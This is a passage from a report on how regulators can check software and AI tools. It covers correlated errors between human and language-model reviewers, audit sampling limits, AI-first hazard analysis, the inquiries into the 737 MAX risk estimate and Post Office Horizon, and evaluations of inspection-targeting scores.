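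Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. If two checkers miss shares *p* and *q* of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then

share missed by both = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4% when their misses are uncorrelated, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when it is perfect, because the second reviewer then catches nothing the first missed. The share of errors both miss can never exceed the miss rate of the better reviewer.

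Two reviewers can miss the same error if they rely on the same source. For example, if both check the draft against the same spreadsheet, neither will notice that technicians miscounted the stuck valves recorded in it.

### One AI model checking another

A regulator might ask one language model to check what another has written. This is cheap, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so using better models does not necessarily make the check more independent.

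Adding more models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

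When all nine panel members agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. A licensing reviewer would still be unwise to treat unanimous agreement as near proof.

The evidence for choosing a checker from another developer is mixed. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on true and false claims, using probes that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Many of the claims were much simpler than those in a safety case, where the effects may differ in size.

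Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a larger benefit on a task closer to document review. Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify some of the records from the same-model reviews.

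A regulator can detect some errors shared by two models even without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

A check that uses different evidence is probably more useful than another opinion on the same text. Ordinary software can recalculate a draft's figures from the source data, and an inspector can compare the number of stuck valves it reports with the plant's maintenance log. Both checks can fail, but they are unlikely to fail in the same places as a language model.

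### What a clean audit sample can support

As in the test of the completeness tool, an auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the tool's error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would be free of errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a shortcut for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, which is to take 3/*n* as the upper limit on its probability after *n* cases without one, where *n* is over 30.

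The limit holds only if the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches 80% of them, the audit has in effect covered 240 of the 300 items, and the limit rises to 1.25%. Even with an auditor who misses nothing, finding one error in the 300 items would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

An error limit of 1% may be fine for spelling mistakes but too high for errors that could contribute to an accident. If a tool handles 50,000 cases a year (an illustrative number), a rate just under 1% allows almost 500 errors. If one output in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, about 97% of samples of 300 outputs would contain none. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, an auditor would need to check about 30,000 outputs and find no dangerous errors. Sampling is also a poor way to find the last few errors in a single document. If two errors remain in a draft of 1,000 statements, an auditor who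 checks 300 of them has a 49% chance of missing both.

As with the fire analysis, staff can check every item in which an error could be dangerous and sample the rest. They can also deliberately insert dangerous errors to measure how often the tool or its reviewers catch them, which takes far fewer cases than waiting for real errors to occur.

Analysts can also be too cautious with these limits. If they use a 95% upper limit for each factor in the accident formula, the product is more pessimistic than a 95% limit should be. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this problem for combined probabilities in general. Sampling the inputs together avoids it.

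### When AI assistance narrows the search

These calculations use a fixed catch rate for reviewers. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, March 2026) argues that reading an AI's analysis first makes safety engineers worse at finding what the AI missed. The shadow is the set of hazards they no longer consider.

Siddique's model starts from a hypothetical complete list of a system's safety issues and measures quality by the share that a team finds. In the illustrative case, an engineer working alone finds 85% and the AI finds 65%. If the AI writes the first draft and the engineer reviews it, four effects reduce the engineer's chance of finding each issue that the AI missed.

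| Effect | What happens | Share of ability kept (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The AI's categories shape which hazards come to mind | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking the AI's list uses up most of the effort | 0.3 |
| Confidence | Engineers drop some hazards because the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | Managers shorten the schedule because the draft came quickly | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies the four numbers, which leaves the engineer with about 10% of the original ability. The engineer then finds 8.6% of the issues that the AI missed, instead of 85%:

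0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

Together they find 68% of the issues, which is fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

The model's main bound states how good the AI must be for this arrangement to do no harm. If *h* is the share the engineer finds alone and *s* is the share of ability kept, the AI has to find at least

*h*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *sh*)

With the numbers above, this is about 84%. Siddique gives 74%, which does not follow from the formula. The correct figure makes the requirement stricter. The AI has to be almost as good as the engineer because the engineer adds so little to its draft.

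Siddique recommends changing the order of work. The model predicts that an engineer who analyses the system first and then asks the AI for gaps will find 90%, compared with 68% when the AI goes first and the engineer reviews its work. If people and the AI work separately and pool their results, the model predicts 88%, but this figure assumes three people, whereas the 68% assumes one. With one person, the formulas give 84% for separate work. That figure cannot be right, because a team that keeps everything its members find cannot do worse than the engineer's own 85%.

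The results depend heavily on the chosen numbers, which Siddique says nobody has measured in safety engineering. If each of the four effects left 90% of the engineer's ability, AI-first review would almost match the engineer alone. If the AI found 90% of the issues, the pair would find about 91% even under the full shadow. Siddique says the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values, but AI-first review can either hurt or help depending on which plausible values are used.

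Some of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. It treats discoveries as proportional to effort when calculating the attention effect, but engineers probably find the more obvious hazards first, which would make the loss smaller. It assumes that an engineer free of the shadow would find 85% of the issues the AI missed, which may be too high because those issues are likely to be harder than average. It also assumes that the engineer keeps every correct finding in the AI's draft.

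Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each arrangement. In the closest experiment so far, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed programs containing planted problems, with or without a review by GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Developers who had the AI's review concentrated on the places it pointed to. They found more minor problems than developers working unaided but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. This fits the attention effect, but the experiment did not find the drop below unaided performance that appears in Siddique's illustrative numbers.

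## What inquiries found in two failures, the 737 MAX risk estimate and Post Office Horizon

The FAA used a spreadsheet method to estimate the risk of flying the Boeing 737 MAX, and Britain's Post Office kept its branch accounts on the Horizon system. Neither used machine learning, but both cases are relevant to AI tools because an institution acted on software output that it did not or could not test. Investigators later worked out much of what had gone wrong inside each organisation.

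### The estimate for the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The pilot manual did not mention MCAS, according to Good Morning America. US investigators found that the pilots in this crash and a later one faced a barrage of alarms, which probably confused them further.

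About a month after the first crash, the FAA used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate what would happen if nobody fixed the fault. The Columbian reports an estimate of 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, or about one crash every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix that was supposed to be quick. In March 2019, just over four months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157 people. The FAA and other regulators grounded the aircraft only after this second crash. KSL's *US House report* also covers these events.

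TARAM is a longer version of the airliner formula in the previous section. In FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a draft revision that came out after these events, the expected number of deaths is

F × U × T × N × CP × FIR × EO

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | How often the fault occurs per flight hour |
| U | Hours that an average aircraft flies per day |
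| T | Days in the period |
| N | Number of aircraft affected |
| CP | Chance that the fault leads to a crash or other unsafe outcome |
| FIR | Share of the people on board who die in such an outcome |
| EO | Number of people on board |

The first four numbers give the expected number of faults. CP is often a product of several probabilities and should include the crew factor. The MAX figures work out at 190 deaths per crash, almost exactly the number killed in the Indonesian crash, so the analysts seem to have assumed that hardly anyone would survive.

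According to The Columbian, a fleet risk above 0.02 requires the FAA at least to issue an airworthiness directive, which is a binding order to operators. The MAX's risk of 15.4 was 770 times that threshold, so nobody could have taken the result to mean that the aircraft was safe. The FAA had issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, some weeks before the estimate. It alerted pilots to the fault and told them how to respond, but the instructions proved inadequate.

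The decision to keep flying depended instead on the risk during the months it would take to fix the fault. For large aircraft, the draft handbook sets a guideline of three expected deaths for that period. If the 2,921 deaths were spread evenly over 35 years, six months would account for about 42. Only part of the eventual fleet was flying in late 2018, so the real figure would have been lower. But it would have been as low as three only if the fleet was about a fourteenth of its average lifetime size, or if the new instructions prevented most of the crashes. This is only a rough guide to the FAA's reasoning, because the agency was working from the 2011 edition of the handbook. Still, a board looking at the lifetime total would also have needed to ask how many aircraft were flying and how well pilots would cope.

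### Where the inputs come from

Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he once chose a crew factor for an analysis that was not about the MAX. He asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to respond wrongly to a particular failure, and their estimates varied hugely. He settled on 1 in 100, based on an average of their answers and his 35 years of experience with flight controls. Jones said TARAM gives the FAA a standard method but "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

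Estimating how often a fault occurs can also require judgement. If a fault has never occurred, the FAA suggests a rate of 0.693 divided by the total hours flown. At that rate, there would have been an even chance of seeing no faults so far. The rule of three from the previous section gives a limit about four times as high. The FAA prefers the lower figure because it wants a best estimate rather than a cautious limit. However, a board that compares only the best estimate with a threshold has no margin for error if the true rate is higher.

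A design error such as the one in MCAS is present in every aircraft, so it has no frequency of its own. In such cases the FAA tells analysts to use the frequency of another event in the chain leading to an accident. For the MAX, that event would presumably be a false sensor reading.

Despite its weaknesses, TARAM is more rigorous than what it replaced. Before the first handbook in 2011, the FAA had no formal method for most such problems in large aircraft and relied mainly on engineering judgement, according to FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. Analysts now have to write down each assumption and how confident they are in it, so a reviewer can question them.

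### The Corrective Action Review Board

TARAM results go to a Corrective Action Review Board, a group of FAA specialists who assess the analysis, decide whether the risk is acceptable and agree on what to do. Under the FAA's current order, an engineer must bring the board any hazard whose calculated risk is above two-thirds of the guideline. The board can accept the engineer's recommendation, choose another course or ask for more information. If its members cannot agree, the manager of the responsible branch decides. If the risk is above the guideline and the board decides to do nothing, that manager must sign a memo accepting the risk.

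The board includes at least three engineers besides the one presenting, along with people from flight testing, production oversight and aircraft operations. The FAA intends it partly to reduce the number of safety decisions that depend on a single person. But an engineer who understands flight controls may know little about probability, so a board of such engineers may have trouble questioning a risk calculation.

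The board also relied heavily on TARAM for some of its decisions. The manual used by the FAA's Seattle office, which handled Boeing aircraft still in production, listed other factors for deciding whether a condition was unsafe, such as lessons from past accidents. But the National Academies found that the board judged how urgent a problem was from only two TARAM outputs, the expected harm over the next 90 days and the time until the risk would reach the guideline for the correction period. An error in the crew factor would distort both outputs.

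### What the National Academies found

Congress ordered a review of TARAM in a 2020 law passed in response to the crashes. The National Academies published the review in 2022. FAA managers had refused to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the committee, so the committee could judge the method but not how the FAA had applied it to the MAX. Tarek Milleron, whose niece died in the second crash and who had pushed for the review, called the refusal stonewalling. The FAA said it welcomed outside scrutiny.

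The committee found problems at every stage, from the data to the decision. Most inputs had no stated uncertainty, and the handbook did not always specify which data to use. Analysts depended on data from manufacturers and airlines, but no agreement required these companies to supply it on time. FAA offices could reach different answers about the same fault because some used the TARAM worksheets, others used a related method called TARA, and Seattle had its own set of three spreadsheets.

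The committee also criticised the sensitivity tests, which were optional and varied only one input at a time. It found the treatment of crew reliability weak, and wanted the FAA to measure the reliability of cabin crew and maintenance workers as well as pilots. The nuclear industry has methods for this, which break a task into steps, estimate the error rate for each and adjust for stress, fatigue and training. These methods also have weaknesses, and some of the older ones are poorly suited to situations that change quickly, such as a cockpit emergency.

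The FAA had only one recognised TARAM expert and no formal training in the method. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator who served on the committee, told The Columbian that the agency used to have two or three experts but had lost all but one to retirements and other departures. An agency with one expert has trouble getting its analyses checked independently, because the person best able to criticise an analysis may have helped to produce it or to design the method.

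The FAA also had no documented process for independent review of TARAM results. The committee listed four ways to check a risk analysis: repeat it in parallel, compare it with experience, have outside experts examine the result, or audit the process that produced it. Parallel analysis usually costs too much to do for every case. Comparison with experience is often impossible because the aircraft is new or the event is rare, and the MAX was only in its second year of service. That leaves expert review and process audits, and the FAA required neither.

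### What the FAA has changed since

The committee made 13 recommendations with deadlines of 6 to 18 months, all of which had passed by mid-2024. The FAA revised its order on monitoring aircraft fleets in October 2023 and has since amended it to cover uncertainty more fully. In March 2025 it published drafts of a new TARAM handbook and policy statement for comment (MARPA, *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*, 2025). Judging by these documents, the FAA has acted most clearly on internal review and least clearly on modelling and data about crews.

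| Subject | What the National Academies recommended | What the FAA's documents provide |
|---|---|---|
| Place in decisions (2 recommendations) | Make TARAM consistent with other safety orders, and document how to combine it with other safety principles | Mostly done on the first. On the second, the draft policy calls TARAM one of several factors |
| Data (2) | Agree with industry on what data to supply, and measure how reliably crews act | Partly done. Agreements are voluntary, and analysts may use expert opinion when data on crews are missing |
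| Modelling (3) | Consider calculating the effect of linked failures, improve the software tools, and rank what contributes most to a risk | Little sign of completion. Analysts should consider asking a specialist office about linked failures |
| Uncertainty (2) | Measure it where practical, and say how boards should take it into account | Partly done. Analysts should run a sensitivity study when uncertainty is high |
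| Independent review (1) | Study the need for peer review and quality assurance | Done in part, and in practice. Someone who did not do the analysis must review it before the board meets |
| Expertise (3) | Designate several experts, train staff and start a research programme | Partly done. Board members must have training, and specialist offices can advise |

The requirement for a second reviewer is probably the most valuable change. The FAA's order states it with "must", the only word that creates a requirement in that order. But the reviewer still works for the FAA and may share the analyst's assumptions. The order only recommends that the people who present an analysis not also decide on it.

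The FAA and the National Academies still seem to disagree about how to handle uncertainty. The committee wanted boards to see the combined effect of all the main uncertainties. In the draft handbook, the FAA advises analysts to vary only one or two inputs and not to set every input to its high value at once, because the result could be an unrealistic worst case. It also rejects deliberately cautious estimates, saying they could divert engineers from more serious problems. The FAA is right that a worst case on its own can mislead a board. But simulation would show how likely combinations of high values are, so the agency could include them without exaggerating them.

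The FAA's order now also requires staff to report the TARAM findings and recommendations to Congress when an airworthiness directive is likely after a fatal accident involving a large aircraft. This could make it harder for the FAA to keep its risk analysis from outside reviewers after another crash like Lion Air's.

### How the Post Office treated Horizon's figures

Horizon recorded the transactions in each post office and calculated how much cash and stock should be there. Fujitsu built and ran it, and the Post Office began installing it in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. Their contracts made them liable for losses they caused through carelessness or error, but the Post Office demanded that they cover any shortfall Horizon showed.

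Suppose a customer deposits £2,000 in cash and a software fault records the deposit twice. Horizon then shows £4,000 in the till, which holds only £2,000. The £2,000 shortfall looks the same as if a clerk had stolen the money. Telling the two apart requires the detailed transaction records, but subpostmasters could see only some of these. Fujitsu held the full audit records and charged the Post Office for requests above an annual quota, and the Post Office often went to court without those records.

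Every cash count was in effect a small validation test of Horizon. An unexplained shortfall could mean a software fault, a clerk's mistake or theft. The Post Office generally ruled out a software fault, so it used shortfalls as evidence against the people who reported them, although they were also the best available evidence of faults in Horizon.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Many other subpostmasters avoided court but lost their businesses or paid for shortfalls from their own savings.

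### What managers and directors heard about faults

Managers had specific warnings by 2010, when Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a fault that had put the accounts of about 60 branches out of balance. The meeting notes record a concern that news of the fault could affect court cases and give branches a reason to blame Horizon for future shortfalls.

Also in 2010, Rod Ismay, a senior manager, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He later told the public inquiry that his managing director had asked for reasons to be confident in the system, not for a balanced investigation. He argued in the report against an independent review, partly because any sign that the Post Office doubted Horizon would mean that "all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed". Anyone relying on the report for assurance would have had to notice for themselves that it gave only one side of the case.

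In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight. In its interim report in July 2013, the firm described two faults that had affected 76 branches but said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. The Post Office emphasised the second finding in public. That finding was true but largely irrelevant to prosecutions, because a prosecution depends on whether the software was right in one branch on particular days, not on whether it usually works.

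A week later, a barrister named Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had not told the courts about faults he knew of. The engineer later told the inquiry that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness. Paula Vennells, then the Post Office's chief executive, told the inquiry that nobody had shown her Clarke's advice at the time.

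In 2014 the accounting firm Deloitte reviewed documents about Horizon's controls but did not test whether the controls worked. It noted that central staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's agreement, but the Post Office continued to deny publicly that anyone could alter branch records remotely. In 2016 the chairman, Tim Parker, received a legal review that recommended further investigation of Horizon. On legal advice, he did not give the full review to the other directors. The Post Office dropped the further investigation after subpostmasters sued.

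The directors therefore received several kinds of assurance that were weaker than they may have sounded. Without any knowledge of programming, they could have asked whether anyone had tested the software itself, who had chosen the questions, and whether they were reading the original report or someone's account of it.

### What the courts and the inquiry found

In 2019 the High Court gave two judgments in a case brought by about 550 subpostmasters, one in March on their contracts and one in December on the software. In the December judgment, the judge, Peter Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that faults in it and its successor had caused false shortfalls. The version in use by 2019 was much better. Fraser compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu staff could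 change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and had done so.

The judge had help that earlier defendants had lacked, from an IT expert on each side and from Fujitsu's internal records of known faults, which became available during the case. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster, had fought a similar claim without a lawyer in 2006 and 2007, and the High Court found no fault in Horizon. He had to repay about £26,000 and cover the Post Office's costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

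In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate them properly or disclose them to defendants. The court also said the Post Office had effectively reversed the burden of proof, since subpostmasters had to explain shortfalls the prosecution had not proved were real. In May 2024 Parliament passed an act quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own act.

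The public inquiry, chaired by retired judge Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. It covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, and leaves a detailed account of who was to blame to later volumes. But Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams found that the scandal may have led at least 13 people to take their own lives.

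### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it easier for the Post Office to rely on Horizon records in criminal cases. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who used a computer record as evidence in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule, partly because it was hard to satisfy for complex systems and partly because the Commission thought that most computer errors were easy to detect or came from the data entered. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

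Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. If a defendant produced some evidence of a fault, the prosecution would have to prove that the system was reliable. But the best evidence was in Fujitsu's fault records, and subpostmasters often could not get it without first showing why they doubted Horizon.

There is a reasonable case for some form of presumption that computers work correctly, because courts would waste a great deal of time if prosecutors had to call an expert to vouch for every text message or bank statement. But the presumption suits a clock or speedometer better than a large accounting system, which may handle millions of transactions correctly and still fail when two rare events coincide.

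The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025. It suggested treating evidence that software generates differently from material that a device merely records, such as digital photographs. The call for evidence did not itself change the law. Many devices now process what they record, so courts applying the distinction would still have to decide how much processing counts as generating evidence.

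A regulator can create the same problem without any legal rule. If staff must accept a risk score unless they can prove it wrong, but only the supplier can see how the software produced it, few will be able to object. It would be fairer to require whoever relies on the score to show that it is reliable for that purpose, and to give people who doubt it access to the records.

### Who had the data, and who could say no

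Both institutions depended on companies for crucial information, the FAA on Boeing and the airlines for data and the Post Office on Fujitsu for audit records. The Post Office was in the stronger position because it was Fujitsu's customer and could have obtained more records than it did. Subpostmasters, who had the most reason to check Horizon, had the least access to the records. A regulator that buys an AI tool can avoid some of these problems by securing rights to its logs and fault reports in the purchase contract.

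Both organisations also lacked independent expertise. The FAA had only one expert in its own method, and the Post Office relied on engineers at the company that had built the system, who had an interest in defending it. Second Sight had the expertise and independence that US bank supervisors look for in effective challenge, but not the standing to change the Post Office's position. The Post Office ended Second Sight's contract in 2015.

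The Post Office's incentives are easier to see in the record than the FAA's. Admitting doubts about Horizon would have threatened current prosecutions and cast doubt on old ones, so each conviction gave the Post Office more to lose from an honest review. Grounding a new aircraft would have disrupted airlines and hurt Boeing, but the FAA's published estimate doesn't show how much this influenced the decision. In its report, the majority staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

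The Post Office trusted software output that was often wrong, whereas the FAA had output that indicated serious danger and seems to have put too much trust in the measures meant to contain it. Better software might have prevented many of the false shortfalls in Horizon, but a more accurate TARAM estimate might not have led the FAA to ground the MAX if officials still expected pilots to cope until the fix was ready.

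### How far two failures can be generalised

Because inquiries cover only failures, it is hard to tell from them which practices raise the risk of failure. Suppose 100 agencies each depend on one expert and two of them suffer a serious failure. Inquiries into those two would find that each depended on one expert, but so did the other 98. Finding out whether a second expert reduces the risk would require comparing agencies that have two experts with agencies that have one.

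Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The second MAX crash does not prove that the FAA's estimate was wrong. If the estimated 15.4 crashes were spread evenly over 35 years, the chance of at least one in the three months after the estimate would have been about 10%. The fleet was smaller then than it would later become, so the chance was lower than that, which makes it more likely that the estimate was too low. The evidence against Horizon is much stronger, because the court examined fault records from many branches over many years.

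The FAA could test TARAM more fairly by taking every analysis from a given period, including those that led to no action, and comparing the predicted number of faults with the number that occurred. This would work for component failures but not for crashes, which are too rare. The FAA's order already requires engineers to monitor aircraft in service after a corrective action and check that the risk is under control, so the agency should have some of the data it needs.

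## How inspection-targeting scores have performed against outcomes

A regulator that ranks sites for inspection can compare each score with what its inspectors later found, whereas the FAA cannot test a crash estimate against crashes. Researchers have made this comparison for restaurants, hospitals, imported food, waste sites and workplaces. Some scores identified more problems than the regulator's own choices did, and at least one did no better than chance. In the two studies that compared a simple rule with a more elaborate one, the simple rule did nearly as well or better.

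### Building a score

In 2015 Chicago's health department began using a model to decide which restaurants to inspect first. The city published the model's code and data, which allowed outsiders to re-analyse it. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) is one such re-analysis.

The city's analysts used records of 17,075 routine inspections from 2011 to 2014 to build a model that predicts whether an inspector will cite at least one of 14 critical violations. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to give a weight to each of 16 facts, such as the result of the last inspection, the time since then and the number of burglaries nearby. The weighted facts add up to a score, which converts into a probability. The department ranks restaurants by that probability, and a manager uses the ranking and other knowledge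 to draw up the inspectors' schedule.

Choosing which outcome a score should predict is a policy decision, though it can look technical, and a board can discuss it without knowing any statistics. Chicago's model treats food at the wrong temperature and rodents in the kitchen as the same event, because both are critical violations. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Regulatory Fairness Through Machine Learning* describes a study of water-pollution enforcement in which such design choices changed which communities the regulator would target.

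### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 sites, of which 100 are dangerous. Its score flags 80% of the dangerous sites and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flags (7.5%) are right. The wrong flags outnumber the right ones because they come from a group 99 times as large.

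The score is still useful for deciding where to send inspectors. They would find 80 dangerous sites by visiting the 1,070 flagged sites, but only about 11 by visiting 1,070 sites at random. With time for only 200 visits, they would find about 15 among the flagged sites, compared with 2 among sites chosen at random. Whether it is worth making 13 visits to find each dangerous site depends on how much time and disruption a visit involves and what harm it can prevent. It probably is if a visit takes half a day and the danger is an explosion, but not if every inspection closes the site for a week.

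The same flag would be poor grounds for a penalty, since more than nine in ten flagged sites are not dangerous. The lack of a flag would not justify ignoring a site either, because 20 of the unflagged sites are dangerous. A single figure for accuracy can also mislead board members. This score classifies 90% of sites correctly, but a score that flagged nothing would classify about 99% correctly.

### Evidence from the field and from past records

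In October 2024 the food regulator in China's Zhejiang province tried an AI model in Hangzhou. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials planned 100 batches of food samples by their own judgement and another 100 with the help of the model's risk scores for different types of outlet. The same team collected both sets. Eleven batches failed under the AI-guided plan and nine under the manual one.

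Wang and colleagues count this as an improvement, but chance could easily produce a gap of two. If the true failure rates were 11% and 9%, the regulator would need about 3,500 batches under each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The officials also made limited use of the scores. They took no samples from outlet types with very low scores and divided the 100 batches almost equally among the other seven types. They took 15 batches from farmers' markets, which had the highest score, and 14 from wholesale markets, which had a much lower score. None of the wholesale batches failed. The ranking may therefore be better than the overall result suggests.

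Most evaluations are simulations on past records, which are cheaper but easier to misread. Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, tested a formula on inspections of restaurants and other food businesses in Santa Clara County, California:

risk = (100 − last inspection score) × e^(−0.01 × days since that inspection)

In 7,953 inspections from July 2025 onwards, visiting the 30% of businesses with the highest risk would have found 49% of major violations, compared with about 30% for random visits. A simpler rule of visiting every business that scored below 90 last time would have found 65% with 36% of the inspections, which is more major violations per visit.

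This may be partly because the formula halves a restaurant's risk about every ten weeks after an inspection, even if the restaurant did badly. A restaurant that scored 70 a year ago now has a risk of 0.8, while one that scored 95 last week has a risk of 4.7.

Bhat and colleagues also looked at eight restaurants that the county had closed because of vermin. The formula flagged none of them in advance, and the researchers conclude that no score based only on inspection history could have done so. But seven of the eight had scored below 90 at their last inspection, so the simple rule would have flagged those seven.

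A version that added customer reviews, which a language model sorted for signs of danger, also caught seven of the eight closures, on average 117 days ahead. It flagged two of six comparison restaurants that never closed, so seven of its nine flags (78%) were right. That percentage would not hold across a whole county, because more than half of the restaurants in this test had closed. If the system flagged even a tenth of ordinary restaurants, most of its flags would be wrong. The researchers also tuned the system's settings on the same eight closures.

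Some apparent false alarms may be real problems that the owner fixed before an inspector visited. One flagged restaurant raised its score from 84 to 100 at its next inspection. Bhat and colleagues suggest testing this by sending inspectors to some flagged restaurants, withholding other flags, and comparing the findings.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a large field test of a model that selects hazardous-waste sites for inspection. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, by researchers who built the model with the agency, reports that past records suggested it would raise the share of inspections that found severe violations by 46%. Those records covered only about 2% of sites, so the estimate might not have held for the others. When the national field test compared the model's targets with the EPA's own, the share was 79% higher for the model's targets.

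The University of Chicago's E&E Lab, which helped to develop the model, reports a gain of 82% and says it proposed the contest because results on past data had not convinced regulators. Their caution was reasonable, since the estimate from past data was wrong, though in the model's favour. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It*, a proposal for a randomised trial of a similar tool for air pollution, reports that the EPA then extended the model nationwide. The developers are reporting on their own work, but a direct contest with the agency's usual targets is much stronger evidence than a simulation.

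### A hospital score that did not predict ratings

England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates hospitals and other care providers, introduced a score called Intelligent Monitoring in 2013. It covered about 150 indicators for each hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. Each indicator earned 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk. The score was the total as a percentage of the worst possible total. A trust with six indicators at "risk" and three at "elevated risk" would score

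(6 × 1 + 3 × 2) ÷ (150 × 2) = 4%

That put it in the fourth of six bands. The first band, for scores of 7% or more, was the riskiest. Every indicator had equal weight, so low flu vaccine uptake among staff could add as many points as a high death rate.

*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the ratings from 103 later inspections of 90 trusts. The CQC had committed to inspecting every trust regardless of its score, so the comparison includes many trusts that looked safe. On average, the score was 77 days old when the inspection began.

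Inspectors gave one of the two lower ratings, "Requires improvement" or "Inadequate", to 39 of the 50 trusts in the three riskier bands (78%) and 43 of the 53 in the three safer bands (81%). As a predictor of these lower ratings, the score was right for only 48% of trusts, whereas predicting a lower rating for every trust would have been right for 80%. When four in five providers have problems, a regulator gains little from targeting inspections, even with an accurate score.

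The score did slightly better at identifying the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 6 of the 27 trusts in the riskiest band "Inadequate" (22%), compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). Chance could explain that difference. A regulator that inspected only the riskiest band would also have missed more than half of the "Inadequate" trusts. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the CQC could not use the tool to set priorities, though 13 "Inadequate" ratings are too few to rule out that the score had modest value for finding the worst trusts.

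The researchers offer several possible reasons for the failure. Equal weights may have obscured the useful indicators, and trust-wide figures can hide one bad department. Inspectors may also have judged things that the indicators did not measure, or given unreliable ratings. Adding complexity would not obviously have helped, since *Wisdom of patients* recounts that an earlier CQC tool with hundreds of weighted indicators drew heavy criticism, partly for being too complex.

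### When a score predicts the inspector

Unreliable inspection results are an even bigger problem when analysts use them to train a model. Chicago had sorted its inspectors into six groups, and the strongest predictor of a critical violation was which group had made the previous visit. The "purple" group found critical violations in 40.6% of its inspections and the "brown" group in 2.4%.

The model multiplied a restaurant's predicted odds of a critical violation by about 17 if its previous inspector was in the purple group rather than the brown group, but by only 1.5 if its last inspection had found a critical violation. A restaurant with a clean record could therefore go to the front of the queue because of who had inspected it.

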